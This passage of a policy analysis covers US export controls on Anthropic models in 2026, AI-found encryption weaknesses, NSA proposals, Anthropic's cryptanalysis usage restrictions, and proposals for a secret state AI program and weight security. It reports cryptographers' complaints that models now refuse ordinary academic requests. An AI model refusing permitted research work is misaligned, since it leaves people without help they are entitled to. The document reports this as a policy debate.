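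Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about the same provisions on June 18. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), in one place mistakenly puts section 744.22(b) in Title 14 of the federal regulations. The export rules are in Title 15, as the letter's first question correctly states.

Each provision fits the order only partly. BIS can impose the military-intelligence rule by private letter, but the rule concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the intelligence arms of their armed forces. The order is much broader and bars even Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement based on this rule unprecedented.

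The emerging-technology provision seems better suited to a worldwide control. But the members of Congress wrote that the statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place, and that an is-informed letter did not need one. Commerce seems to have relied on the emerging-technology provision to apply the control worldwide and on the is-informed provision to act quickly, without clearly meeting the conditions of both.

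A more basic objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export. Under the relevant regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, someone "releases" technology or software by letting a foreign person see or receive technology or source code. A Fable 5 customer types a request and gets an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the developer's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use. This suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

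The government's best reply is probably that a model's answer can itself be dangerous. If a model writes a working program for breaking into a network, a foreign customer receives it much as if an American engineer had emailed it. Mayer Brown thinks Commerce may have been targeting such output rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. The government's argument would justify a control on attack code more easily than a control on all use of the model, including harmless uses such as drafting a letter.

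The objections look strong, especially the one about remote access, but a court may not rule on them soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Since Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, the court may decide that it has nothing left to settle, as the Dutch appeals court did in Fouchier's case. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to do the same, even if it expects to win in court.

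### Foreign staff

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5, a model some of them had presumably helped to build. More than half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The institute, which supports the controls, believes some of these foreign researchers, particularly Chinese citizens, might steal or misuse a model.

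If that was the danger, the order was too broad, because it treated staff from allied countries the same as staff from China, and also too narrow, because it named only two models. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June with no export controls on it, so the same employees may have been free to work with a more powerful model. The institute wants companies to disclose such unreleased models to the government.

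A lasting order of this kind would do far more damage than a two-week one. The company would have to divide its research teams by nationality or apply for licenses that BIS reviews with a presumption of denial. The order would also affect customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of everyone who used AI at work.

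### The charge of political motive

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. The Commerce Department then restricted Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

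Other facts fit this suspicion less well. The warning came from Amazon, not from an official with a grudge, and Commerce lifted the controls within weeks. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which harshly criticizes the president, says the order may have been legitimate and another administration might have acted similarly.

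The earlier quarrel may have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic, even if it was not the reason they acted. The evidence is clearer that they came to value export controls as a way to discipline companies. When The Information asked Michael in October whether such controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were and cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent. Under that approach, a company's exposure to export controls depends on how well it cooperates as well as on what its models can do.

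### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

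Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Developers outside the small group that deals with the White House therefore can't know in advance what it expects of them.

On September 29 Trump met the heads of several large technology companies and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls, independent audits, board supervision, and attention to cybersecurity and biological risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no means of enforcement and doesn't settle who could stop a company if an auditor found something dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the text,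 but the companies that signed it had seen Commerce take Anthropic's best models offline three months earlier.

In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first full meeting. Michael, one of its vice chairs, is responsible for relations with the AI companies and for how they report incidents.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto licensing system" because companies now wait for approval before releasing their strongest models and have reason to fear the consequences if they don't. The administration maintains that participation is voluntary, as Trump's order states. OpenAI described its limited launch of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step.

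Kessler largely conceded the critics' point. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets a model, and that the industry had now learned this. Requests that officials can back with such tools are hard to call voluntary, so "licensing" seems a fair description for the leading American companies' most capable models.

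This licensing is unusual, however, because applicants have no published standard to meet, no firm deadline for a decision and no clear way to appeal. Courts have generally required such protections when a license restricts speech. Their absence also makes favoritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Just Security's article on the June 2 order warns that the largest companies could help write the rules and use them to keep out smaller competitors.

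Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both support a law that would let the government restrict AI releases. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In response to calls for clearer rules, Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

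### How far the precedent reaches

The June order controlled who could use two models. It did not stop anyone from publishing research about them, and Anthropic was free to criticize it in public the same day. It is therefore quite different from the injunction against *The Progressive*, and a weaker precedent for secrecy than it first appears. The order worked only because Anthropic had never released the models' weights.

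An is-informed letter binds only its recipient. To control comparable models from other companies, Commerce would have to send each company a similar letter or write a general rule. Even a general rule would do little to restrict a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI.

Export law also gives companies an awkward incentive to publish their weights, because controls that apply to secret weights probably don't apply to weights anyone can download. BIS could try to close this gap by adding model weights to the short list of things that stay under control after publication. The closest precedent is the rule on gun files, which a machine can use directly, much as it can use weights. Such a rule could deter an American company from publishing weights that aren't already public, but the company would probably challenge it on free speech grounds, and it would not affect copies already in circulation.

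The exemption for fundamental research, which protects results that researchers intend to publish, could matter more for discoveries made by AI. A company that finds something dangerous and keeps it secret may lose that protection. If BIS controlled the subject, the company could then need a license to discuss the discovery with its foreign researchers.

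## Late 2026: encryption weaknesses found by AI and the NSA's proposed rules

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies reported them privately to the US government. By December 8, officials had confirmed the discoveries without describing them, and the NSA was reportedly considering rules for people in the AI industry who work on the mathematics behind encryption.

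### Why nobody can prove that encryption is safe

Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and seem very hard to undo. For example, it is easy to multiply the primes 61 and 53 to get 3,233, but finding the primes from 3,233 takes longer. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in any useful time. An RSA user publishes the product and keeps the primes secret, so anyone who could factor the product could read the user's messages.

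Elliptic-curve cryptography, which many websites and phones use, relies on a different puzzle. The user starts from a public point on a curve, repeats a fixed operation a secret number of times, and publishes the final point. An attacker has to work out that number.

Nobody has proved that either puzzle is hard. Cryptographers believe both are because many capable people have looked for a fast solution and failed, which is good evidence. In the 1990s, people arguing over key length assumed that an attacker would try every key. A mathematical shortcut avoids most of that work, so a key may protect less than its length suggests. Researchers already know that a large enough quantum computer could solve both puzzles, which is why they developed post-quantum cryptography. The new worry is that an ordinary computer might solve them with a better method.

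Such a method would not break all encryption at once. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) repeats an old description of cryptography as a mixture of mathematics and "muddle". RSA and elliptic curves have a lot of mathematical structure that an attacker may be able to exploit. AES, the cipher that scrambles most data once two computers share a key, consists largely of muddle, and few people expect new mathematics to defeat it. The danger is therefore greatest when computers first agree on a key or check each other's identity, as when a browser connects to a bank.

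### How the secret came out

The companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

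VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies did so, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News. Google's cryptography research effectively stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

On November 28 Cook described speculation that AI laboratories were holding back results too dangerous to release. The speculation arose partly from what the companies had not published. AI had recently helped to prove theorems in many areas of mathematics, but cryptography was conspicuously missing. Flerov had drawn the same kind of inference from what American physics journals had stopped publishing.

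Cook himself had doubts. He pointed out that proving a conjecture most mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't break any encryption, because an attack needs a new idea. His objection was reasonable, but four days later the government confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in use.

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how journalists uncovered the pauses. The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. On December 3, The New York Times attributed this, and a similar pause at Anthropic, to a request from the NSA. On December 6, Reuters reported that Google had paused too.

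### The warning of December 2

On December 2 the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a separate statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office confirmed the companies' discoveries but said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call to move faster. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

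The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, including some that websites commonly use. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that these operators already faced a January 1 deadline under the agency's existing rules. The guidance was only advice for everyone else. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

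The agencies did not name the systems at risk, but Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his post alongside a report that British officials had also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

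People responsible for computer security had little other information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, posted one statement late on December 3 that named no algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the public was working from "analysis and breadcrumbs". He understood that the experts who knew more had promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value.

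Still, defenders can act on a vague warning in this case. A programmer can't repair an ordinary software flaw without knowing where it is, but the remedy for a weakness in RSA or elliptic curves is to replace them, whatever the weakness is. The secrecy mainly hurts organizations that can't replace everything at once and need to know which systems to fix first.

### The joint statement of December 5

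Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account three days later. They said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", and that updating the existing methods' software would not fix them because the flaw was in the underlying mathematics. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They also wrote that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

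The companies did not say which systems had weaknesses, how or exactly when they had found them, or how much computing an attack would take. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also defended their research, writing that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This argument is odd coming from companies that had reportedly paused such work, and it may have been a mild protest.

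Outsiders can't check the companies' reassurances, and the companies have an obvious interest in keeping people calm. But they have also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is evidence that they are sincere. A company that thought the danger remote would be unlikely to take on that expense, so the decision also makes the phrase "no immediate threat" less reassuring.

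### The papers that Anthropic did publish

Many people confused these secret findings with mathematics that Anthropic had published on November 30. Kelley (2026), in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, counts four papers, all on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Several post-quantum systems rely on questions about such grids that seem very hard to answer, even for a quantum computer. A WIRED post meant to calm "doomsday rumors," reproduced in Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), explained that the research did not concern the encryption in wide use today.

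The main result is a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, whose points follow extra patterns. Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that using it against today's systems would take quantum computing of "astronomical proportions". The papers do not improve the known attacks that use ordinary computers against mainstream lattice cryptography, and they do not affect unstructured lattices.

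Anthropic agreed that the work had no practical consequences for current security, but said it had lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. Ben-Sasson (2026) points out in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the post-quantum systems governments and businesses are now installing rely heavily on these lattices. He recommends building systems that can switch algorithms easily and also using methods based on hashes, or digital fingerprints. He runs a company whose technology uses hashes, so he benefits from doubts about lattices, but his advice to keep an alternative ready is still sensible.

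Anthropic therefore treated two kinds of mathematical attack very differently, which is easy to defend. Nobody will be able to use the lattice attack for years, if ever, so publishing it lets defenders choose safer designs and gives attackers almost nothing. An attack on encryption already in use could help a capable government much sooner. But defenders are now moving from systems with a secret weakness to systems that fewer people have tested. They need cryptographers to keep looking for weaknesses in lattice-based encryption, and restrictions on AI-assisted cryptanalysis could hinder that work.

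### What the NSA reportedly wants

Reuters' sources described three proposals that the NSA had shared with AI companies. People in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work would need US security clearances. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would get the first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.

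Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The table distinguishes the reported requests and proposals from the confirmed discoveries.

| Claim | Basis as of December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | US agencies, British officials, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed it |
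| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Anthropic and OpenAI stated it publicly |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing | VandeHei reported it without naming sources |
| The NSA asked companies to pause | Several news organizations reported it from unnamed sources |
| The NSA is considering clearances, limits on customers and a first look | Two unnamed sources told Reuters |
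| The weaknesses affect elliptic curves | The New York Times reported concern about them; no official has confirmed it |
| How the attacks work and what they would cost | Unknown to the public |

On December 8, the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It said that it worked with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied trying to slow technological progress (Grubbs 2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*). An agency could truthfully say this and still have asked companies to pause one narrow line of research, so the reply doesn't settle the main dispute. It also doesn't rule out the three proposals.

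Other evidence suggests that the government did intervene. The companies acknowledged consulting it about disclosure. On a podcast released on December 6, Sam Altman said the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such choices. Grubbs also cites a December 4 Financial Times report that the NSA wanted to limit further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. If the report is accurate, the "pause" may have meant continuing the research in secret.

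A clearance rule would affect foreign staff most. Companies would have to seek exemptions for them or limit important research to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work because it had been classified. Junior researchers, who build their careers on published results, would have very little to show a future employer.

The reports don't show what the NSA means by a "first look." A company might only have to send the agency a finding a day before publication, or it might have to wait for permission to publish. Requiring permission would be a prior restraint, with the legal problems that defeated earlier controls.

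### Anthropic limits its customers

Anthropic adopted something close to one of these proposals on December 8. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* banned customers from using Claude models to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that such cryptography relies on. New safeguards on three models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, enforce the ban by blocking requests.

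Customers can still add encryption to an app, find bugs in encryption software, and replace outdated methods. Anthropic admits that the safeguards may also block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity (the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said safeguards had to keep pace with the models' fast-improving mathematical abilities, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*.

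Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on Opus, or fewer than 6 in 100,000. At that rate, ordinary customers will hardly notice them, but the estimate is a poor guide to the effect on cryptographers, who make up a tiny share of the company's users. If 5 sessions in every 100,000 involved cryptography research, Anthropic could block all of them and still stay below its figure. The estimate also leaves out Fable and Mythos.

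The limits apply to all customers, including the security professionals who have wider access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for work such as authorized attempts to break into a client's network. Anthropic evidently trusts these customers with tools for attacking software but not with new attacks on ciphers, perhaps because replacing a cipher takes much longer than repairing software.

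The ban also covers attacks on post-quantum cryptography, so eight days after publishing its lattice papers, Anthropic stopped its customers from using Claude to extend them. Anyone who wants to extend them can still use an open-weight model, which may be less capable but whose developer can't enforce such a ban.

### The case for control

Altman's argument is about who should decide. He called AI-assisted code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was a special case because the government had such a strong interest in it. His argument has some merit, because a company cannot judge how much a broken cipher would harm military communications it isn't allowed to know about, and it has no authority to accept that risk for the country. Altman also needs the government's goodwill, since officials limited the release of one of his models in June.

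But the NSA both protects American messages and reads foreign ones, so it may want to use a weakness before anyone repairs it. Castro recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed secret NSA efforts to undermine encryption. The agency had influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. Castro adds that the United States and its closest intelligence allies still press companies for access to encrypted messages.

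This history is a good reason to distrust a rule that gives the NSA the first review and provides for no review by anyone else. However, the agency's conduct in December counts against that distrust. It urged operators to abandon the vulnerable systems quickly, which is the opposite of what it would do if it mainly wanted to keep reading other people's traffic. Even Soghoian, who writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as malicious, found it the most useful source of technical information that week.

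According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a thief who wanted a mathematical method would need to steal far less than a model's weights. A pause reduces the danger because it leaves spies with no new results to steal.

The obvious response is to guard the results better. A small team working on isolated computers could continue the research with less risk of a leak, which seems to be what the NSA wanted, according to the Financial Times. This would protect the findings but give up most of the outside scrutiny that makes open cryptography trustworthy. Secrecy would also help only as long as China couldn't find the same results on its own.

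The best argument for secrecy is that defenders need time. Replacing encryption takes months or years, and publishing an attack before they finish would give criminals and hostile governments a head start. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Changing the encryption can't protect messages they have already recorded, but keeping the attack method secret can delay their reading them, and some secrets lose their value in the meantime.

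This argument supports withholding the findings that companies already have. It supports a pause in research much less, because a pause doesn't stop a rival from rediscovering existing results just as quickly. A pause helps only if further research would turn a theoretical attack that needs too much computing power into a practical one that might then leak. That is a real possibility, given that the companies thought computing power was what they still lacked.

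### The case against it

Soghoian thinks restrictions will fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans cannot. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. They are surely right that a permanent monopoly is impossible, but the government doesn't need one if it only wants defenders to finish migrating first. Neither shows that a delay of several months would be useless.

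The pause also sets the United States back in its competition with China. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, a large share of a lead that some estimates put at only 90 days. A long halt in this field could use up much of the American lead in it.

Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing an attack on a system in use, but she objects to slowing discovery itself, which would leave cryptographic systems less thoroughly tested. This distinction seems right, and it would let companies continue the research while withholding dangerous results. That approach depends on companies keeping those results secret, though, and the NSA evidently doubts that they can. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on those products.

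Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, argues that engineers would use AI to work out which systems a new attack threatens, compare possible replacements and design better ones. Safeguards that block these requests would deprive defenders of help just as they start a huge migration. Anthropic's exceptions for repairs and updates partly answer this objection, but they don't clearly protect someone choosing between two new designs, because the best way to choose is to try to break both.

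He also expects large firms such as Google and Oracle to negotiate access to less restricted models, leaving small companies and independent researchers without it. Gross found a similar pattern in wartime patents, where secrecy did little harm to large firms and contractors. Grubbs predicts that some cryptographers at American universities will move to Europe and others will join AI companies to do research they can't publish. Talented foreign students may choose to study elsewhere.

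Most of this is prediction, and Grubbs's own work is at stake. His evidence so far is that colleagues report models refusing ordinary academic requests that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He concedes that the first effects on universities will look trivial to outsiders. He fears that AI safety will let the NSA end independent research in cryptography, which it failed to do in its earlier disputes with academics.

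That outcome is possible but far from certain. Cryptographers published important work for decades without AI, and they can still use foreign and open-weight models. But if AI becomes as common a tool in mathematics as the computer, researchers without the best models will fall behind even if nobody forbids them to publish. In the 1980s the NSA had to ask professors for their papers, whereas an AI company can now refuse the help a professor needs to write one, without a court order or a published explanation.

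Companies and the government could meet several of these objections by giving vetted academics access to unrestricted models, setting an end date for each restriction, and letting experts outside the NSA review its decisions. Academic access would be the simplest to start with, since Anthropic already vets security professionals. On December 8, however, Anthropic extended the limits to those professionals. Microsoft's president went further the same day, suggesting that the ability to break encryption might belong only in government institutions and national laboratories.

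### How much time would secrecy buy?

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. From the public warning on December 2, 2026, to June 30, 2027, is 210 days. If a rival finds the weaknesses 90 days after the warning, secrecy protects only the first part of the migration:

210 − 90 = 120 days uncovered

The 90-day figure came from estimates that one unnamed source mentioned, and it described how far Chinese models trail American ones in general. Nobody has published an estimate for this discovery. A rival's model could be much further behind in mathematics, or the rival's researchers could already have the result.

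Most organizations will also take longer than the two AI companies. Kelley notes that the recent forecast for moving to post-quantum cryptography had been 2029. The table compares the companies' target with a migration that lasts until the end of 2029.

| Time from the warning until a rival finds the result | Uncovered days, migration ends June 30, 2027 | Uncovered days, migration ends December 31, 2029 |
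|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 120 | 1,035 |
| 180 days | 30 | 945 |
| 365 days | 0 | 760 |

A six-month gap would cover most of the companies' own migration, and a gap of 210 days or more would cover all of it. For the slower organizations, even a year of secrecy would leave more than two years uncovered. They would need about four years, which is how long GCHQ had the RSA method to itself. If a rival took 90 days, bringing their deadline forward to June 2027 would remove 915 days of exposure, more than any plausible period of secrecy would.

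The calculation also counts from December 2, when the public learned of the discoveries, although the companies had made them earlier. Suppose that the companies found the weaknesses on October 15 and a rival was 90 days behind. The rival would then find them on January 13, only 42 days after the warning, when the companies' migration would still have 168 days left. The companies have not revealed when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate the real number. The warning may have shortened the gap further, because rivals could learn from it that there was something to find and roughly where to look.

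However, a rival that rediscovers the mathematics may not be able to use it. If an attack needs as much computing power as VandeHei's account suggests, the attacker must also have the chips, and might use them on only a few valuable targets. Ordinary shoppers would then have less to fear than governments and defense companies. Computing power would limit who could carry out the attack even after the idea had spread, at least until someone found a version that needed less of it.

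### If the method leaks early

Secrecy could also end if someone who knows the method reveals it before any rival rediscovers the weaknesses. The harm from such a leak depends on how quickly defenders can respond.

If people learned that common website software had an unrepaired flaw, attackers would start looking for it at once, but website owners could take their sites offline for a few days, install the update when it arrived, and reopen.

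A bank could not wait out a leaked attack on RSA or elliptic curves in the same way, because it can't stay offline for the months or years it takes to replace them. An organization has to find every place it uses these methods, including in equipment bought from other companies, and make sure the computers at both ends of each connection can use the new method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their critical systems first, which would limit what an early leak exposed.

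## Proposals for a secret state program or an international treaty

The NSA's reported proposals cover one branch of mathematics, but some people want governments to control far more AI research. One group would put the most powerful AI inside an American state program, guarded like the wartime atomic bomb laboratories. Another would have the United States and China jointly limit such AI and let inspectors check that both comply.

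### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, made the best-known case for a state program in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He argued that a country that built superintelligence even a few months before its rivals might gain an overwhelming military advantage, that companies could not protect it from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command it. He concluded that the US government would step in by 2027 or 2028 and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

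He did not necessarily expect the state to buy the laboratories. The arrangement might look more like the Pentagon's dealings with the companies that build its aircraft.

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both methods and weights, starting with the methods, because a thief who learned how to train better models could keep making them, while stolen weights would provide only one model. He estimated that the methods then under development would help a rival as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. He cited as precedent the graphite measurement that Fermi's group withheld in 1940, though withholding it made a difference only because of a German error.

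As of December 8, 2026, the leading American AI laboratories are still commercial companies. Aschenbrenner may be right that they can't stop a determined state from stealing their secrets, but a government might not be able to either. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow while working at Los Alamos, a heavily guarded government laboratory.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. Its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority for their orders under defense supply rules. People who cite the recommendation as support for a secret laboratory are reading too much into the name,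 because it did not call for secrecy and companies could have taken the money and gone on publishing.

### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested a narrower approach on December 8, 2026. His *AI safety can't wait* (Smith, 2026) warns that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to keep the public safe. He wants governments to decide which risks should be "set off limits to private parties" (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). These could include systems that threaten encryption or critical infrastructure (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Microsoft Says Some AI Is Too Dangerous for Private Firms*). *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the plan, officials could halt the release of a leading model by mid-2027, and companies could not build AI to break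 encryption.

Microsoft's longer policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), takes a more tentative position than the company's president. It calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous abilities off limits. It asks legislators to create powers in advance for officials to use in steps. Officials would first demand more information and tests, then set conditions on a model's release. If that wasn't enough, they could restrict a developer's computing power or bring the work under stronger public control.

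It is harder for a state to reserve an ability for itself than to reserve a material. A model that is very good at mathematics will probably also be good at cryptanalysis, whether or not anyone trained it for that. A private developer finds this out after training, when it already holds the weights. A law could then require the company to block certain requests, as Anthropic now does, or to hand over the model. The American rule on isotope separation also applies only once private research shows promise, but it relies on inventors to report their own work, and an AI company that did so would lose a product.

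In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) suspects Microsoft of proposing rules to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, because compulsory tests and customer identity checks cost a small company proportionately more. Microsoft also signed the July letter against restricting open-weight models, and a compulsory test before release would presumably apply to those models too.

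Other AI companies have moved in the same direction but differ on how much power to give officials. Giella reports that Amodei also wants a mandatory waiting period before some uses of AI, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. OpenAI is more cautious about letting officials block a model. None of the three has proposed handing over all of its research.

### What it takes to keep weights from a state

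A secret program needs a building that foreign intelligence services can't get into, physically or electronically. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy institute RAND, describes 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five levels of security against them. The first level stops amateur hackers, while the fifth is meant to withstand the world's best spy agencies when a theft is their top priority.

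Such an agency may assign a thousand or more people to the theft for years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Its hackers attack the network while its officers recruit an employee and its technicians tamper with hardware before delivery. Others measure the building's power use and radio emissions for clues to the model inside. The defenders would need a sealed data center with no connection to outside networks, armed guards, a ban on phones and fitness trackers, and checks on every supplier. An AI program would also need two people to approve sensitive actions, a rule the NSA adopted after Edward Snowden's leaks.

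Weights have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. Suppose the file is two terabytes. Over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second, a thief could copy it in about half an hour. If the data center's outgoing connection carries only one megabyte a second, the same theft takes:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second ≈ 23 days

Guards have a fair chance of noticing that. Slowing the connection does not protect a training method or a mathematical attack on a cipher, because an employee can memorize either one.

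The protection also weakens once people start using the model. Researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to ensure that the weights of an internet-connected AI system can't leak. A state program could avoid this risk by keeping its model offline, but then hospitals, businesses and most of the people who repair software would get nothing from it.

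Companies are unlikely to reach the fifth level by themselves. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* explains that a company that spends enough to stop China's best hackers risks falling behind competitors that don't. It proposes helping companies get power and building permits for giant data centers, starting at five gigawatts, if they meet security requirements. That would provide much of the security Aschenbrenner wants without a government laboratory.

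The national laboratories are not fully secure either. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that Los Alamos already runs OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratories keep nuclear weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of the research around them is less protected, and every company or university that joins a project gives hackers another way in. A spy who wanted only a commercial model might also break into a system close to nuclear work, and American officials might mistake the theft for preparation for war.

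### Power, talent and the race

Aschenbrenner responds to the worry about concentrated power by arguing that leaving control with a technology company would be worse, because an elected government has courts, a legislature and a chain of command, while power in a company rests with its chief executive. This is a serious argument, but courts and legislators can check only what they know about, and a program of this kind would hide its work from nearly all of them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) give the risk of concentrated power as a main reason for opposing a single project, since several competing developers can expose one another and none of them can deny everyone else access. They are less sure about security, because a single project gives spies fewer places to attack but also makes it obvious where to attack.

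A more immediate problem for a secret program is losing researchers. By one measure cited by AI Frontiers, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. A background check can take months or years, and many of these researchers might never pass one. Others would refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, said that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup". Physicists who wanted to work on the atomic bomb in the 1940s could not do so elsewhere.

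Nevo replies that most people in an AI laboratory never need to read the weights, so the strictest rules would cover only a small group. That approach works for weights but less well for methods, Aschenbrenner's main concern, because the rules would have to cover the researchers who invent them, and losing those researchers would harm a program most.

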